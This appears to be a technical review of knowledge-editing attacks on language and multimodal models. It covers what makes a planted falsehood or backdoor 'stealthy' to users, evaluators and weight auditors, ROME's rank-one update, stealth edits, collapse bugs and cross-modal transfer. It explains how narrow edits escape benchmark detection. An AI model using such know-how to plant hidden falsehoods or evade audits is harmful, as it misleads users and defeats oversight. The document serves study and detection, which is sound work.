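### Stealthy to whom?

These definitions differ mostly because each assumes a different person is looking. Cryptographers have a standard way to write down such a claim, and it works for edits too. Let $D$ be any test that ends in either an alarm or no alarm. Its advantage is

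$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{edited model})-P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{unedited model})$$

An advantage of 0 means the test is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. An edit is stealthy to a given observer if every test that observer can run has an advantage near 0, so a claim that an edit is stealthy has no definite meaning unless it names the observer.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "latent stealthiness" for the ideal case, in which a backdoor is hard to tell from normal behavior under any relevant inspection. The paper notes that nobody can measure this directly, because no finite set of tests covers every possible inspection. Researchers can only report what particular observers would find, and four observers matter most here.

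| Observer | What they have | What would give the edit away |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Answers to their own questions | A wrong answer on a subject they know |
| Evaluator with benchmarks | Answers to thousands of questions, plus the answer keys | A changed score, or a question that happens to touch the edited fact |
| Auditor with the weights | The edited model file | Something odd in the weights or the internal signals |
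| Auditor with the original weights too | Both files | Any difference between them |

Chen and colleagues say they have "normal users" in mind, but their test relies on benchmarks, which normal users don't run. The test makes some sense as a substitute, because a model that had become much worse in general would annoy its users. But it doesn't cover the more obvious way for a user to catch an edit, which is to ask about the edited fact. When the researchers asked Llama3-8b what vaccines contain, it answered "Antigens" before the edit and "Microchips, RFID, and tracking devices" afterwards, which most people would notice.

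Far fewer people would notice if the model started saying that keratinocytes, a type of skin cell, suppress neurogenesis instead of inflammation. Chen and colleagues found such specialist falsehoods harder to plant on the whole, but casual users are also much less likely to spot them. A benchmark of general ability doesn't capture this difference, because a model can get the same score whether the planted falsehood is absurd or obscure.

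Youssef and colleagues add that an edit doesn't slow the model down, so users can't use response time to tell edited facts from learned ones. This is true of methods like ROME, but I doubt it matters much, because a user who never timed the original model would have nothing to compare with.

An evaluator sees more, because benchmarks come with answer keys and the evaluator can choose questions to suit the model. For example, if a model both writes and draws, it may be worth asking it for a picture, because *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* reports that edits made through text don't reliably carry over to the images such a model generates. If a model is closed and runs on a company's servers, outsiders can only act as evaluators.

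An auditor with the weights can look inside the model, so a backdoor that is stealthy to an evaluator may not be stealthy to an auditor. For example, the poisoned question-answering model's ordinary answers give no hint of the phrase, but according to the paper's title, the phrase can be read in the weights.

An auditor who has the original weights can compare them with the edited ones number by number, and a single changed matrix in an otherwise identical model is easy to spot. Youssef and colleagues argue that edits are hard to detect because they change so little of the model. By their figures, ROME changes at most 1% of the weights, all in a single matrix, and MEMIT at most 3.4%. This argument is reasonable when the auditor has only the edited model. An attacker could also make a comparison with the original less informative by fine-tuning the whole model, so that the weights differ everywhere.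 The comparison would then show that somebody had changed the model, which the publisher might openly admit, but not that the changes included a false fact.

### Two tables of flat scores

The main evidence that editing attacks are stealthy comes from four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), NaturalQuestions (questions with short factual answers), GSM8K (school maths problems) and NLI (judging whether one statement follows from another). The model has to answer without looking anything up.

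Chen and colleagues ran all four on Llama3-8b before and after single edits. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five edits of each kind.

| Model | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| ROME, misinformation | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| ROME, bias | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
| ROME, correcting real errors | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |
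| Fine-tuning, misinformation | 62.00 | 35.20 | 99.52 | 85.16 |
| Fine-tuning, bias | 61.60 | 36.24 | 99.44 | 85.16 |
| Fine-tuning, correcting real errors | 61.64 | 33.92 | 99.48 | 85.20 |

They conclude that the scores "almost remain the same" and that editing attacks are highly stealthy. The biggest drops in the table, 2.48 points on BoolQ and 1.89 on NaturalQuestions, follow edits that corrected real errors, so treating a falling score as a sign of attack would flag those corrections first.

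Mao and colleagues repeated the exercise for EditRisk-Bench. These are their misinformation results on the same model:

| Model | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.20 | 33.00 | 99.60 | 85.20 |
| ROME | 61.10 | 31.90 | 99.60 | 83.90 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.60 | 38.00 | 99.20 | 85.00 |
| IKE | 62.20 | 33.00 | 99.60 | 85.20 |

They also tested Llama2-7B, whose scores changed most after fine-tuning on toxic content. That fine-tuning lowered its NLI score from 75.5 to 73.1 and raised its GSM8K score from 92.3 to 94.5. Mao and colleagues interpret all these results as "strong stealthiness".

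The second study, by Mao and colleagues, adds less support than it appears to. Its three rows for bias edits on Llama3-8B match those of Chen and colleagues exactly, including the standard deviations, so they seem to be the same measurements. But the two papers report different scores for the unedited model. Both give a NaturalQuestions score of 35.88 after a ROME bias edit, which is almost unchanged from Chen and colleagues' unedited score of 35.81 but almost three points above Mao and colleagues' 33.00.

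### Is "almost unchanged" the right reading?

Take the drop on BoolQ after ROME planted misinformation, from 62.40 to 61.12 in the first table. The test probably had 500 questions, since 62.40%, 99.60% and 85.00% are exactly 312, 498 and 425 out of 500, and the averages over five edits fall on matching steps. With $n=500$ questions and a share $p=0.624$ correct, the standard error of the score is

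$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.624\times0.376}{500}}\approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. A different set of 500 questions could easily have moved the score by four points in either direction. A drop of 1.28 points, or roughly six questions, is well inside that range.

However, the researchers used the same questions before and after the edit, which removes much of this noise. The five ROME edits had a standard deviation of 0.89 on BoolQ, so their average has a standard error of about $0.89/\sqrt5=0.40$. The drop is about three times the standard error, so ROME may have done slight but real damage on these particular questions. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only five edits and the full table contains dozens of comparisons.

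Sampling error matters for judging whether the edit made the model worse in general, but stealthiness depends more on whether the edit changed any answers, which scores measure poorly. A net loss of six questions could mean that six answers went from right to wrong, or that 46 did while 40 went from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues set the model to always pick its most probable next token, so any changed answer should be due to the edit, apart from those caused by small numerical differences between computers. An evaluator who had saved the original model's answers could compare them one by one with the edited model's and might find dozens of differences even if the score barely changed.

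Mao and colleagues' fine-tuning raised the NaturalQuestions score from 33 to 38, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 over the five edits, which is too large a change to call "largely unchanged". Planting falsehoods shouldn't make a model more knowledgeable. Perhaps fine-tuning taught it to answer in a form that the scoring accepted more often, or perhaps the two runs used different settings. Either way, someone who knew the original score would have good reason to ask what had happened to the model.

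The IKE row is identical to the unedited row on all four benchmarks, with a standard deviation of zero. Mao and colleagues take this as an advantage of leaving the weights alone. But IKE adds text to the prompt, and it would be odd if five different additions never changed a score. More likely, the planted text wasn't in the prompt during the benchmarks, and they were comparing the original model with itself.

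There are also doubts about the benchmarks. Christopher Clark and colleagues, who created BoolQ in 2019, reported that always answering "yes" scores 62%, the same as Llama3-8b's score before editing. If the model mostly says "yes" by default, its score would be a poor measure of whether an edit damaged its knowledge. The GSM8K scores are suspiciously high. The problems take several steps, and Chen and colleagues' prompt asked for a number without additional context, yet a small model from 2024 reportedly solved 99.6% of them. The scoring may have given credit for something easier than the right answer.

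Whether an edit counts as stealthy can also depend on the choice of benchmark. Chen and colleagues call their bias edits stealthy based on the table above, even though the same kind of edit made the model more biased on unrelated questions. An evaluator who ran a bias test as well as the four general ones could have seen the damage, depending on the edit, because the results varied a lot. After fine-tuning on gender stereotypes, for instance, the racial bias score had a standard deviation of 21.8 points across five edits.

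Both tables cover only text models, and the same four tests would be even less informative for a multimodal one. Text questions bypass the connector, so if an attacker edited only the connector, all four scores would stay the same, even if the model could no longer distinguish between very different images. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned connector was close to this case.

### How many questions would it take to find one edit?

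Suppose an edit affects one query in 100,000 and an evaluator asks random questions. The chance that at least one of $n$ questions touches the edit is

$$P(\text{at least one hit})=1-(1-p)^n$$

with $p=0.00001$. For 10,000 questions this gives

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. To reach 95%, the evaluator would need

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)}\approx 299{,}600$$

so about 300,000 questions. Four benchmarks of 500 questions each would have a 2% chance of touching the edit even once.

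Even if a test question triggers the planted answer, the evaluator may not notice it. One extra wrong answer in 500 lowers the score by 0.2 points, and on BoolQ the evaluator would have to pick it out from nearly 190 other wrong answers. If the evaluator recognises only one planted answer in ten as suspicious, the test needs ten times as many questions, or about three million.

By the same formula, if $n$ random questions turn up nothing wrong, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the edit affects less than about $3/n$ of such questions. For 10,000 questions, that limit is about one in 3,300, so the test would probably miss an edit that affects only one in 100,000.

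However, an edit that rarely affects answers also reaches few users. If the model answers a million queries a day, an edit that affects one in 100,000 will affect about ten a day. An attacker who wants more victims has to pick a more popular subject, and random testing will then find the edit sooner. Users will also encounter the edit far more often than evaluators do, but each user sees a single wrong answer and has no reason to think it was planted.

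Evaluators can also choose what to ask about. Someone worried about landmarks could show the model photos of the 10,000 best-known ones and check the city it gives for each. This takes no more questions than the random test above and would probably catch a false location for the Sagrada Família, though it might take more than one photo. Zhou and colleagues' ROME edits to BLIP-2 produced the new answer on 58.8% of new photos, so a test with one photo would miss such an edit about 41% of the time. If each photo were an independent try, a test with three would miss it about 7% of the time ($0.412^3\approx0.07$). The true figure is probably higher because real photos of one building resemble each other.

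Asking about the right subject does not reveal a backdoor unless the input also contains the trigger. If the trigger were two particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion pairs to try.

A flat benchmark score is good evidence against broad damage, meaning that the edit hasn't made the model more than a few points worse on the kind of question tested. But it is almost no evidence against a narrow edit, which would leave the score flat even if other methods could detect it. Chen and colleagues infer from flat scores that edited and unedited models are hard to tell apart, but they have shown this only for an observer limited to four tests.

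### Footprints in three places

Tajalli and colleagues studied what other observers might see. They took ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers (models that only sort pictures into categories) and measured the traces, or "footprints", that each attack left in three places:

- in the input, by how much the trigger changes the picture
- in the features, by how clearly the model's internal signals for triggered pictures separate from those for clean ones
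- in the parameters, by how far the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive or influential parts of the network

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether these measures rank attacks in roughly the same order, as they would if stealthiness were a single property. They used 76 backdoored versions of one network, ResNet18, trained on four sets of images. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

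| Measures compared | Average correlation within a dataset |
|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.69 |
| Feature with feature | 0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | 0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | 0.42 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

You can tell almost nothing about how well a backdoor is hidden inside a model from how well its trigger is hidden in a picture. A different attack left the smallest footprint in each of the three places. Even Grond, the most balanced attack, was only around the 42nd percentile in its worst place (a lower percentile means a smaller footprint).

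There is only weak evidence for the trade-off the paper's title suggests, in which less noticeable triggers leave more noticeable traces inside the model. The correlation is only −0.28, and the 76 models come from just ten attacks, whose designers worked under different constraints. It is safer to conclude that one kind of measurement can't substitute for another.

DFBA, the attack most like a knowledge edit, changes the model directly and needs no poisoned training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it succeeded every time and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.3%, so an evaluator would have seen nothing wrong. But DFBA places its backdoor in a single channel of each layer, and it scored 413 on a measure of how strongly any channel reacts to the trigger, while no other attack scored above 14.3. DFBA was less conspicuous than several of the others, however, on a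 newer measure that Tajalli and colleagues introduced, which averages over all the channels in the last layer. Two auditors with the same weights could therefore disagree about how conspicuous DFBA is if they computed different statistics.

Failed attacks can also look stealthy. One attack designed to hide in the features worked on fewer than 1% of triggered images in some settings, and an attack that fails to install a backdoor leaves few traces. KN and SERAC looked good on locality for the same reason. Tajalli and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim stealthiness to report success rates and say where they looked, and to include at least one measure from each place if the claim is general. Leaving out the weaker attacks didn't change which one had the smallest footprint in each place, but with a cutoff of at least 80% success, the results for features and parameters each rested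 on a single model.

They also advise against defining stealthiness as evading a defence, as many attack papers do. They ran the attacks against ten defences and found that each defence responded mainly to the kind of footprint it was designed to detect. Evading one defence shows that the attack leaves no footprint of that kind, or that the defence is poor at detecting it.

None of these models was a language model, and every attack needed a trigger. The three parameter measures are also hard to apply to multimodal language models because they rely on the channels of convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. Tajalli and colleagues couldn't apply them to the one transformer they tested, and BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA all use transformers, both to encode images and to produce text. Anyone making the same comparison for an edited multimodal model would first have to work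 out what to measure in its weights.

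## Why can a small change to the weights leave other answers alone?

A model doesn't store each fact separately. It uses the same weight matrices to answer every question, so an edit that moves the Sagrada Família to Barcelona also affects how it processes every other question, though usually by very little. Some short algebra shows how little. Researchers have developed and tested this theory on text models, so applying it to the language model inside a multimodal one is an extrapolation.

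### A layer as a memory

The algebra comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the layer's input into a long vector, and the second turns that vector into the layer's output.

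Meng and colleagues call the long vector a key and the output a value. After a model reads "Sagrada Família", the key identifies the basilica and the value contains facts the model has learned about it, such as its city or architect. Later layers then use the facts relevant to the question.

Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson both described linear associative memories in 1972, long before transformers. Mor Geva and colleagues later argued that the feed-forward layers in transformers work as key-value memories. Meng and colleagues then added evidence about where facts are stored and a formula for changing one.

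They ran the three-run search described earlier on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters. Garbling the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at the end of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, about a third of the loss, while doing the same for attention recovered only 1.6. So the feed-forward layers matter more than attention at that spot.

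### The rank-one update

Let $W$ be the second matrix, so that the memory returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. The editor wants a new matrix $W'$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for the subject's key $k_*$. ROME uses

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where

- $k_*$ is the key for the subject, averaged over several contexts
- $v_*$ is a value that makes the model give the new answer, which the editor finds by optimisation
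- $Wk_*$ is the value that the unedited layer returns, so $v_*-Wk_*$ is the change the editor wants
- $C=KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text, so $C$ records which directions keys commonly share.

The numerator is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. The denominator is a single number. If you multiply $W'$ by $k_*$, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly $v_*$.

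Many other matrices would return $v_*$ for $k_*$, but this one changes the values for the keys in $K$ as little as possible, measured by the total squared change. The inverse of $C$ achieves this by shrinking the update along directions that many keys share. According to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), an evaluation of repeated editing, ROME computes $C$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

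To see what happens to any other key $k$, multiply both matrices by it and subtract:

$$W'k - Wk = p(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*), \qquad p(k)=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit therefore shifts the output for every key $k$ in the same direction, scaled by $p(k)$, which measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$.

The simplest case is when $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. Then $p(k)$ is just the cosine of the angle between the two keys:

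| Angle between $k$ and $k_*$ | Share of the change that $k$ receives |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 |
| About 89°, typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions | 0.016, or 1/64 |
| 90° | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 |

The 1/64 comes from the number of dimensions. A random vector of length 1 has 4,096 entries whose squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096. If we choose the axes so that $k_*$ lies along one of them, the overlap is one of those entries, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$. In three dimensions the typical overlap would be 0.58, so it would be hard to change one fact without changing the others.

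A push doesn't have to change an answer. Suppose the edit shifts the balance between "Barcelona" and "Madrid" by 8 points on some scale. A key at 60° gets a shift of 4 points, and a typical random key gets about 0.13. If the model favoured "Madrid" for the Prado by 5 points, the answer would survive even at 60°, though with only a point to spare. (This treats the later layers as if they passed the push on in proportion, which is only roughly true.)

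### Why related facts suffer more

Real keys aren't random directions, as two facts about the same subject show most clearly. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of a name can't depend on the words after it. "The Sagrada Família is in the city of" and "The Sagrada Família was designed by" therefore produce the same key at the end of the name, and both receive the whole change. Only the choice of $v_*$ can keep the model's answer about the architect correct. Meng and colleagues therefore search for a $v_*$ that also keeps the model's continuation of "Sagrada Família is a" close to what it was, which presumably protects some of the other facts but not all.

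Different subjects can overlap too. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) computed $p$ for every pair among 128 facts in 11 text models, including GPT-J and Llama 3. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that weren't. The researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more items than it has dimensions, so not every item can have its own direction.

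Some pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of four models, $p$ was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. In the same layer of GPT-J, $p$ was 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". At that layer the model has done little more than process the spelling, which may be why similar names overlap. But Hu and colleagues also found overlaps in the other layers, and these were generally greater in later ones.

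The average overlap does not show this. The squares of $p$ over all $N$ keys in $K$ sum to exactly $1/(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$. For a key of average size this is $N/d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, so the typical overlap is $1/\sqrt d$, the same as for random directions. But the disturbance is spread less evenly across real keys than across random directions, with a few keys getting nearly all of it and most getting almost none.

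This explains why the choice of test questions matters so much for locality. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL with two kinds of question, using a different set of edits for each. One kind asked about a random unrelated fact. The other asked about neighbours, which are similar subjects for which the old answer is true. For these, they measured how often the model still preferred the old answer to the new one. The figures are percentages.

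| | Right answers on random facts | Neighbours that keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 23.2 | 40.4 |

The methods differ little in their effect on the random facts, but MEND and fine-tuning did a great deal of damage to the neighbours. For example, when the researchers used MEND to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. The same edit with ROME didn't cause this error.

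ROME looks very good here, but its locality was only 41–50% in EditRisk-Bench, which used different models and questions. The neighbour test is also lenient, because it only compares the probabilities of two answers. A model that switched to some third city would still pass, as long as it ranked "Madrid" above "Barcelona".

Hu and colleagues found less overlap in larger models of the same family. If that trend continues, larger models should be easier to edit without changing other answers, whether the new answer is true or false. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none of their models took images as input. The formula doesn't determine how much the keys from a photo of the basilica overlap with the keys from its name.

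### Intrinsic dimension

ROME's update is linear, so it affects every input at least slightly. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, studied edits that include a detector, which compares the incoming signal with a stored one and adds almost nothing to the output unless the two are very close. How well such an edit leaves other answers alone therefore depends on how often unrelated prompts trigger the detector by accident.

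Sutton and colleagues' answer depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's features, which are the internal vectors that the layer receives. The measure is based on drawing two prompts at random and placing a flat boundary through the feature vector of one, at right angles to that vector. The two prompts can be told apart if the other vector falls on the same side of the boundary as the origin. Each time the failure rate of this test halves, the intrinsic dimension rises by 1. The measure is calibrated so that points spread evenly over a flat disc score 2 and points spread evenly through a solid ball score 3.

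They proved that the chance of a random prompt setting off the edit has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the intrinsic dimension rises. The limit halves with every two extra dimensions. At an intrinsic dimension of 19, at most about one random prompt in a thousand would set off the edit, and at 39, about one in a million. They also proved a corresponding limit for the reverse case, where the test prompt is fixed and the prompt that sets off the edit is random.

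The same measure therefore predicts how precisely someone can correct a model's mistake and how precisely an attacker can introduce one. Sutton and colleagues draw this conclusion, which is hard to avoid because the proof doesn't depend on whether the new response is true.

The proof depends on other assumptions. It covers only edits that use this kind of detector, so it isn't a guarantee for ROME. It assumes that prompts are drawn at random from a distribution with a known intrinsic dimension, but researchers have to estimate that dimension from a sample, and real users and testers don't ask questions at random. The limit applies only to setting off the detector, not to any harm done by removing part of an existing layer to make room for the edit.

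Sutton and colleagues experimented on three text models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B (which isn't a transformer). They made 1,000 single edits from each of two collections of facts, and also put up to 4,000 edits together into an extra block added to the model. In much of each model, almost no other prompt from the same collection set off a given edit. Other prompts set off edits more often in the parts where the measured dimension was lower, as the theory predicts. Hundreds of malicious edits gave similar results.

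The measured dimension was usually far below the number of entries in the feature vectors. This corrects the picture of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, because the relevant number is how many of those dimensions the features use.

This precision has a drawback that matters more for an attacker than for someone making a repair. Sutton and colleagues aim to change the response to a single prompt, and in their tests slightly misspelled versions of that prompt rarely triggered the edit. Such an edit has high locality and almost no generality. A false location for the basilica that appeared only after one exact sentence would mislead hardly anyone. Sutton and colleagues also call these attacks "undetectable", but their theorems support this only for an observer who tries prompts and watches the output, not for one who inspects the weights.

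### Single edits that broke the whole model

For a while, even one ROME edit could ruin a model completely. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, discovered this by applying edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model, and measuring the perplexity of the result. Perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

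where $p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gives to each token of an ordinary text, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity passed 1,000.

For any one model, at most 85 of the 21,919 edits in Meng and colleagues' dataset caused this damage, but it was severe when it happened. The worst edit to GPT-J lowered its score on a test of physical common sense from 75% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%. After another edit, which added the true fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J couldn't write a coherent sentence.

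Locality scores didn't reliably reveal the problem. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score but a perplexity of 6,275. After a harmless edit about Vanderbilt University, it had a locality score of zero and a normal perplexity of 68. Locality for a single edit is measured on very few questions, so a badly damaged model can answer them correctly by chance.

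A few months later, the same group traced the cause to an error in ROME's published code (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*). The denominator of the formula, $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, should contain the same key twice, which makes it a kind of squared length and so always positive. The code used the averaged key in one place and the key for the bare name in the other, so the denominator became an overlap between two different vectors, which can be close to zero.

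The two keys were usually similar enough that this didn't matter. But when the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, its key in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J was unusual, so the denominator was close to zero and the update became enormous.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits that caused collapse | 77 | 85 | 21 |
| Average denominator, those edits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
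| Average denominator, normal edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Perplexity before editing | 69 | 49 | 33 |
| Highest perplexity, original code | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Highest perplexity, corrected code | 71 | 52 | 33 |
| Success rate of those edits, corrected code | 5% | 31% | 19% |

For GPT-2 XL, these averages and the numerator together imply an update roughly 500 times larger than normal. Llama2-7b mostly avoids this problem because it puts a special token before every prompt, so the subject never comes first. Its 21 failures all involve names that end in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and Yang and colleagues couldn't explain them.

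*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently reported the same error and published a corrected version, r-ROME. The correction keeps the model working, but the edit sometimes fails, as the last row of the table shows. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, so that the subject no longer came first, the success rates rose to 91–100%.

The original problem is still easy to reproduce. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, describes an edit that placed China in Antarctica and raised the model's perplexity 50-fold, with a denominator off by three orders of magnitude. Youssef and colleagues reply that later versions avoid such collapses, which is fair only for people who use those versions.

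### What happens after thousands of edits

Small disturbances add up. After $n$ edits, the total change to the value for some untouched key is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(k)\,\big(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i\big)$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and new value in edit $i$, $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before it, and $p_i(k)$ is the overlap between $k$ and $k_i$. Hu and colleagues say this sum grows in proportion to the number of edits, but that is the pessimistic case. Suppose every edit is the same size and every overlap is 1/64. If all the pushes point the same way, 64 edits are enough to disturb an unrelated key as much as one whole edit. If they point in random directions they partly cancel, and it takes about 4,096.

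Much depends on the editing method. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama2-7b. Its perplexity rose from 37.3 to 37.5 with ROME, about 100 with MEMIT, more than 2,000 with constrained fine-tuning and more than 44,000 with MEND. When they used edits known to cause trouble, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits.

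Correcting ROME's code didn't stop the gradual damage. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models edited with r-ROME, the corrected version, still get slowly worse at other tasks as edits accumulate. It concludes that the amount one can edit into a model's weights has an upper limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, give a more specific account of what goes wrong. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate input-output channels of different strengths. They found that Llama 3 8B's general abilities depend mostly on the strongest channels. When they rebuilt the matrices from just the top channels, which held 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its performance on general language tests. Random noise of a fixed size also did the most harm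 in the strong channels.

Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. For about ten rounds, both the edits and the general scores held up. After that the strong channels rotated away from their original directions, and by the last round the model had almost completely collapsed. The timing alone doesn't prove that the rotation caused the collapse, but they also tested this by removing the part of each update that touched the strong channels. Without this protection, general scores fell to nearly zero within 3,000 edits with MEMIT, and within 8,000 with AlphaEdit, a newer method built for long series of edits. With it, models kept 86% of their general performance on average after 10,000 edits.

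However, the protected models lost much of their accuracy on neighbouring subjects. Unedited Llama 3 preferred the right answer for 90% of these subjects, while the protected versions did so for 55–66% after 10,000 edits, depending on the method. The protection keeps the model usable in general, but the edits still change its answers about related facts, as the overlap formula predicts.

These limits mainly affect people who want to keep a model up to date by editing it year after year. They don't affect someone who plants a single falsehood, because one edit doesn't cause the damage that builds up over many.

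## Does an edit made through text also change how the model answers about images, and the reverse?

An edit made through text or images often changes the model's answers in that form but not in the other. For example, an edited model can give different answers to someone who types "Which city is the Sagrada Família in?" and someone who uploads a photo of it and asks "Which city is this building in?" How often this happens depends on the editing method and on whether the editor used text or images. All the results in this section come from researchers openly testing edits on multimodal models.

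### Recognising and recalling

To answer the question about the photo, the model has to recognise the building and then recall its city. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, a benchmark for multimodal editing, called a failure to recognise "misrecognition" and a wrong stored fact "misreading". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the final version of *MC-MKE*, write the combination as

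$$(i,e)\times_{e=s}(s,r,o)=(i,r,o)$$

where $i$ is the image, $e$ is what the model recognises in it, and $(s,r,o)$ is a stored fact with its subject, relation and object. The two halves join only if the thing in the picture is the subject of the fact.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer "Madrid" to a photo of the basilica. The attacker can change what the model recalls about the Sagrada Família, or make the model take the building for the Almudena Cathedral, which really is in Madrid. In a model that applied each edit consistently, the answers would be:

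| Question | Recall edited | Recognition edited |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is this building in? (photo) | Madrid | Madrid |
| What is this building? (photo) | Sagrada Família | Almudena Cathedral |
| Which city is the Sagrada Família in? (no photo) | Madrid | Barcelona |

A tester who asks only the question in the top row can't tell the two edits apart. Confusing them can also cause a well-intentioned correction to introduce a new error. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model mistakes Lionel Messi for Alexis Mac Allister and therefore says that the man in the photo plays for Liverpool. An editor could correct that answer by teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami, but the model would then be wrong about Mac Allister's club.

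### From text to pictures

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, edited facts in text and then asked about them with pictures. For example, they edited a model to say that William Gibson, rather than John Fowles, wrote *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, then showed it a picture of the book and asked who wrote it. The test set has 1,324 examples, with photos from Google. They tried five editing methods on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, and report that the three models behaved much alike. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's answers that matched the edit.

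| Method | Edited in text, asked in text | Edited in text, asked with a photo | Edited with one photo, asked with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 68.6 | 98.3 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.2 | 51.3 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.7 | not reported |

ROME edits nearly always changed the model's answers to text questions, but fewer than a third changed its answer when the question came with a photo. Fine-tuning and IKE appear to work perfectly with photos, but the model probably didn't connect the photo with the edited fact. With IKE, it can copy the name from the prompt, and fine-tuning seems to have taught it to say "William Gibson" whenever someone asks about an author. When shown a different subject and asked the same question, the fine-tuned model answered correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 58% after a ROME edit.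 That gap is large, but the researchers' table has no score for the unedited model, so it's unclear how many of the errors each edit caused.

To explain ROME's poor transfer, Fang and colleagues identified the neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward layers, that contributed most to the answer when the question named the book and when it showed the book. For facts where the text question shared at least 15% of the picture question's neurons, ROME's edits carried over to pictures 75.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% where the overlap was at most 5%.

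This striking difference has another possible explanation. If the model doesn't recognise a book cover, it has to guess the author, so it would use other neurons and a text edit about the book couldn't help. In describing how the benchmark was built, the paper doesn't mention checking that the models could recognise the pictured subjects.

### Both directions

*MC-MKE* does include such a check. Zhang and colleagues kept only facts that LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 could all already answer, both in text and with a photo, and only if all three could also name the subject from the photo. The benchmark also covers edits that go from pictures to text, which Fang and colleagues left out as impractical.

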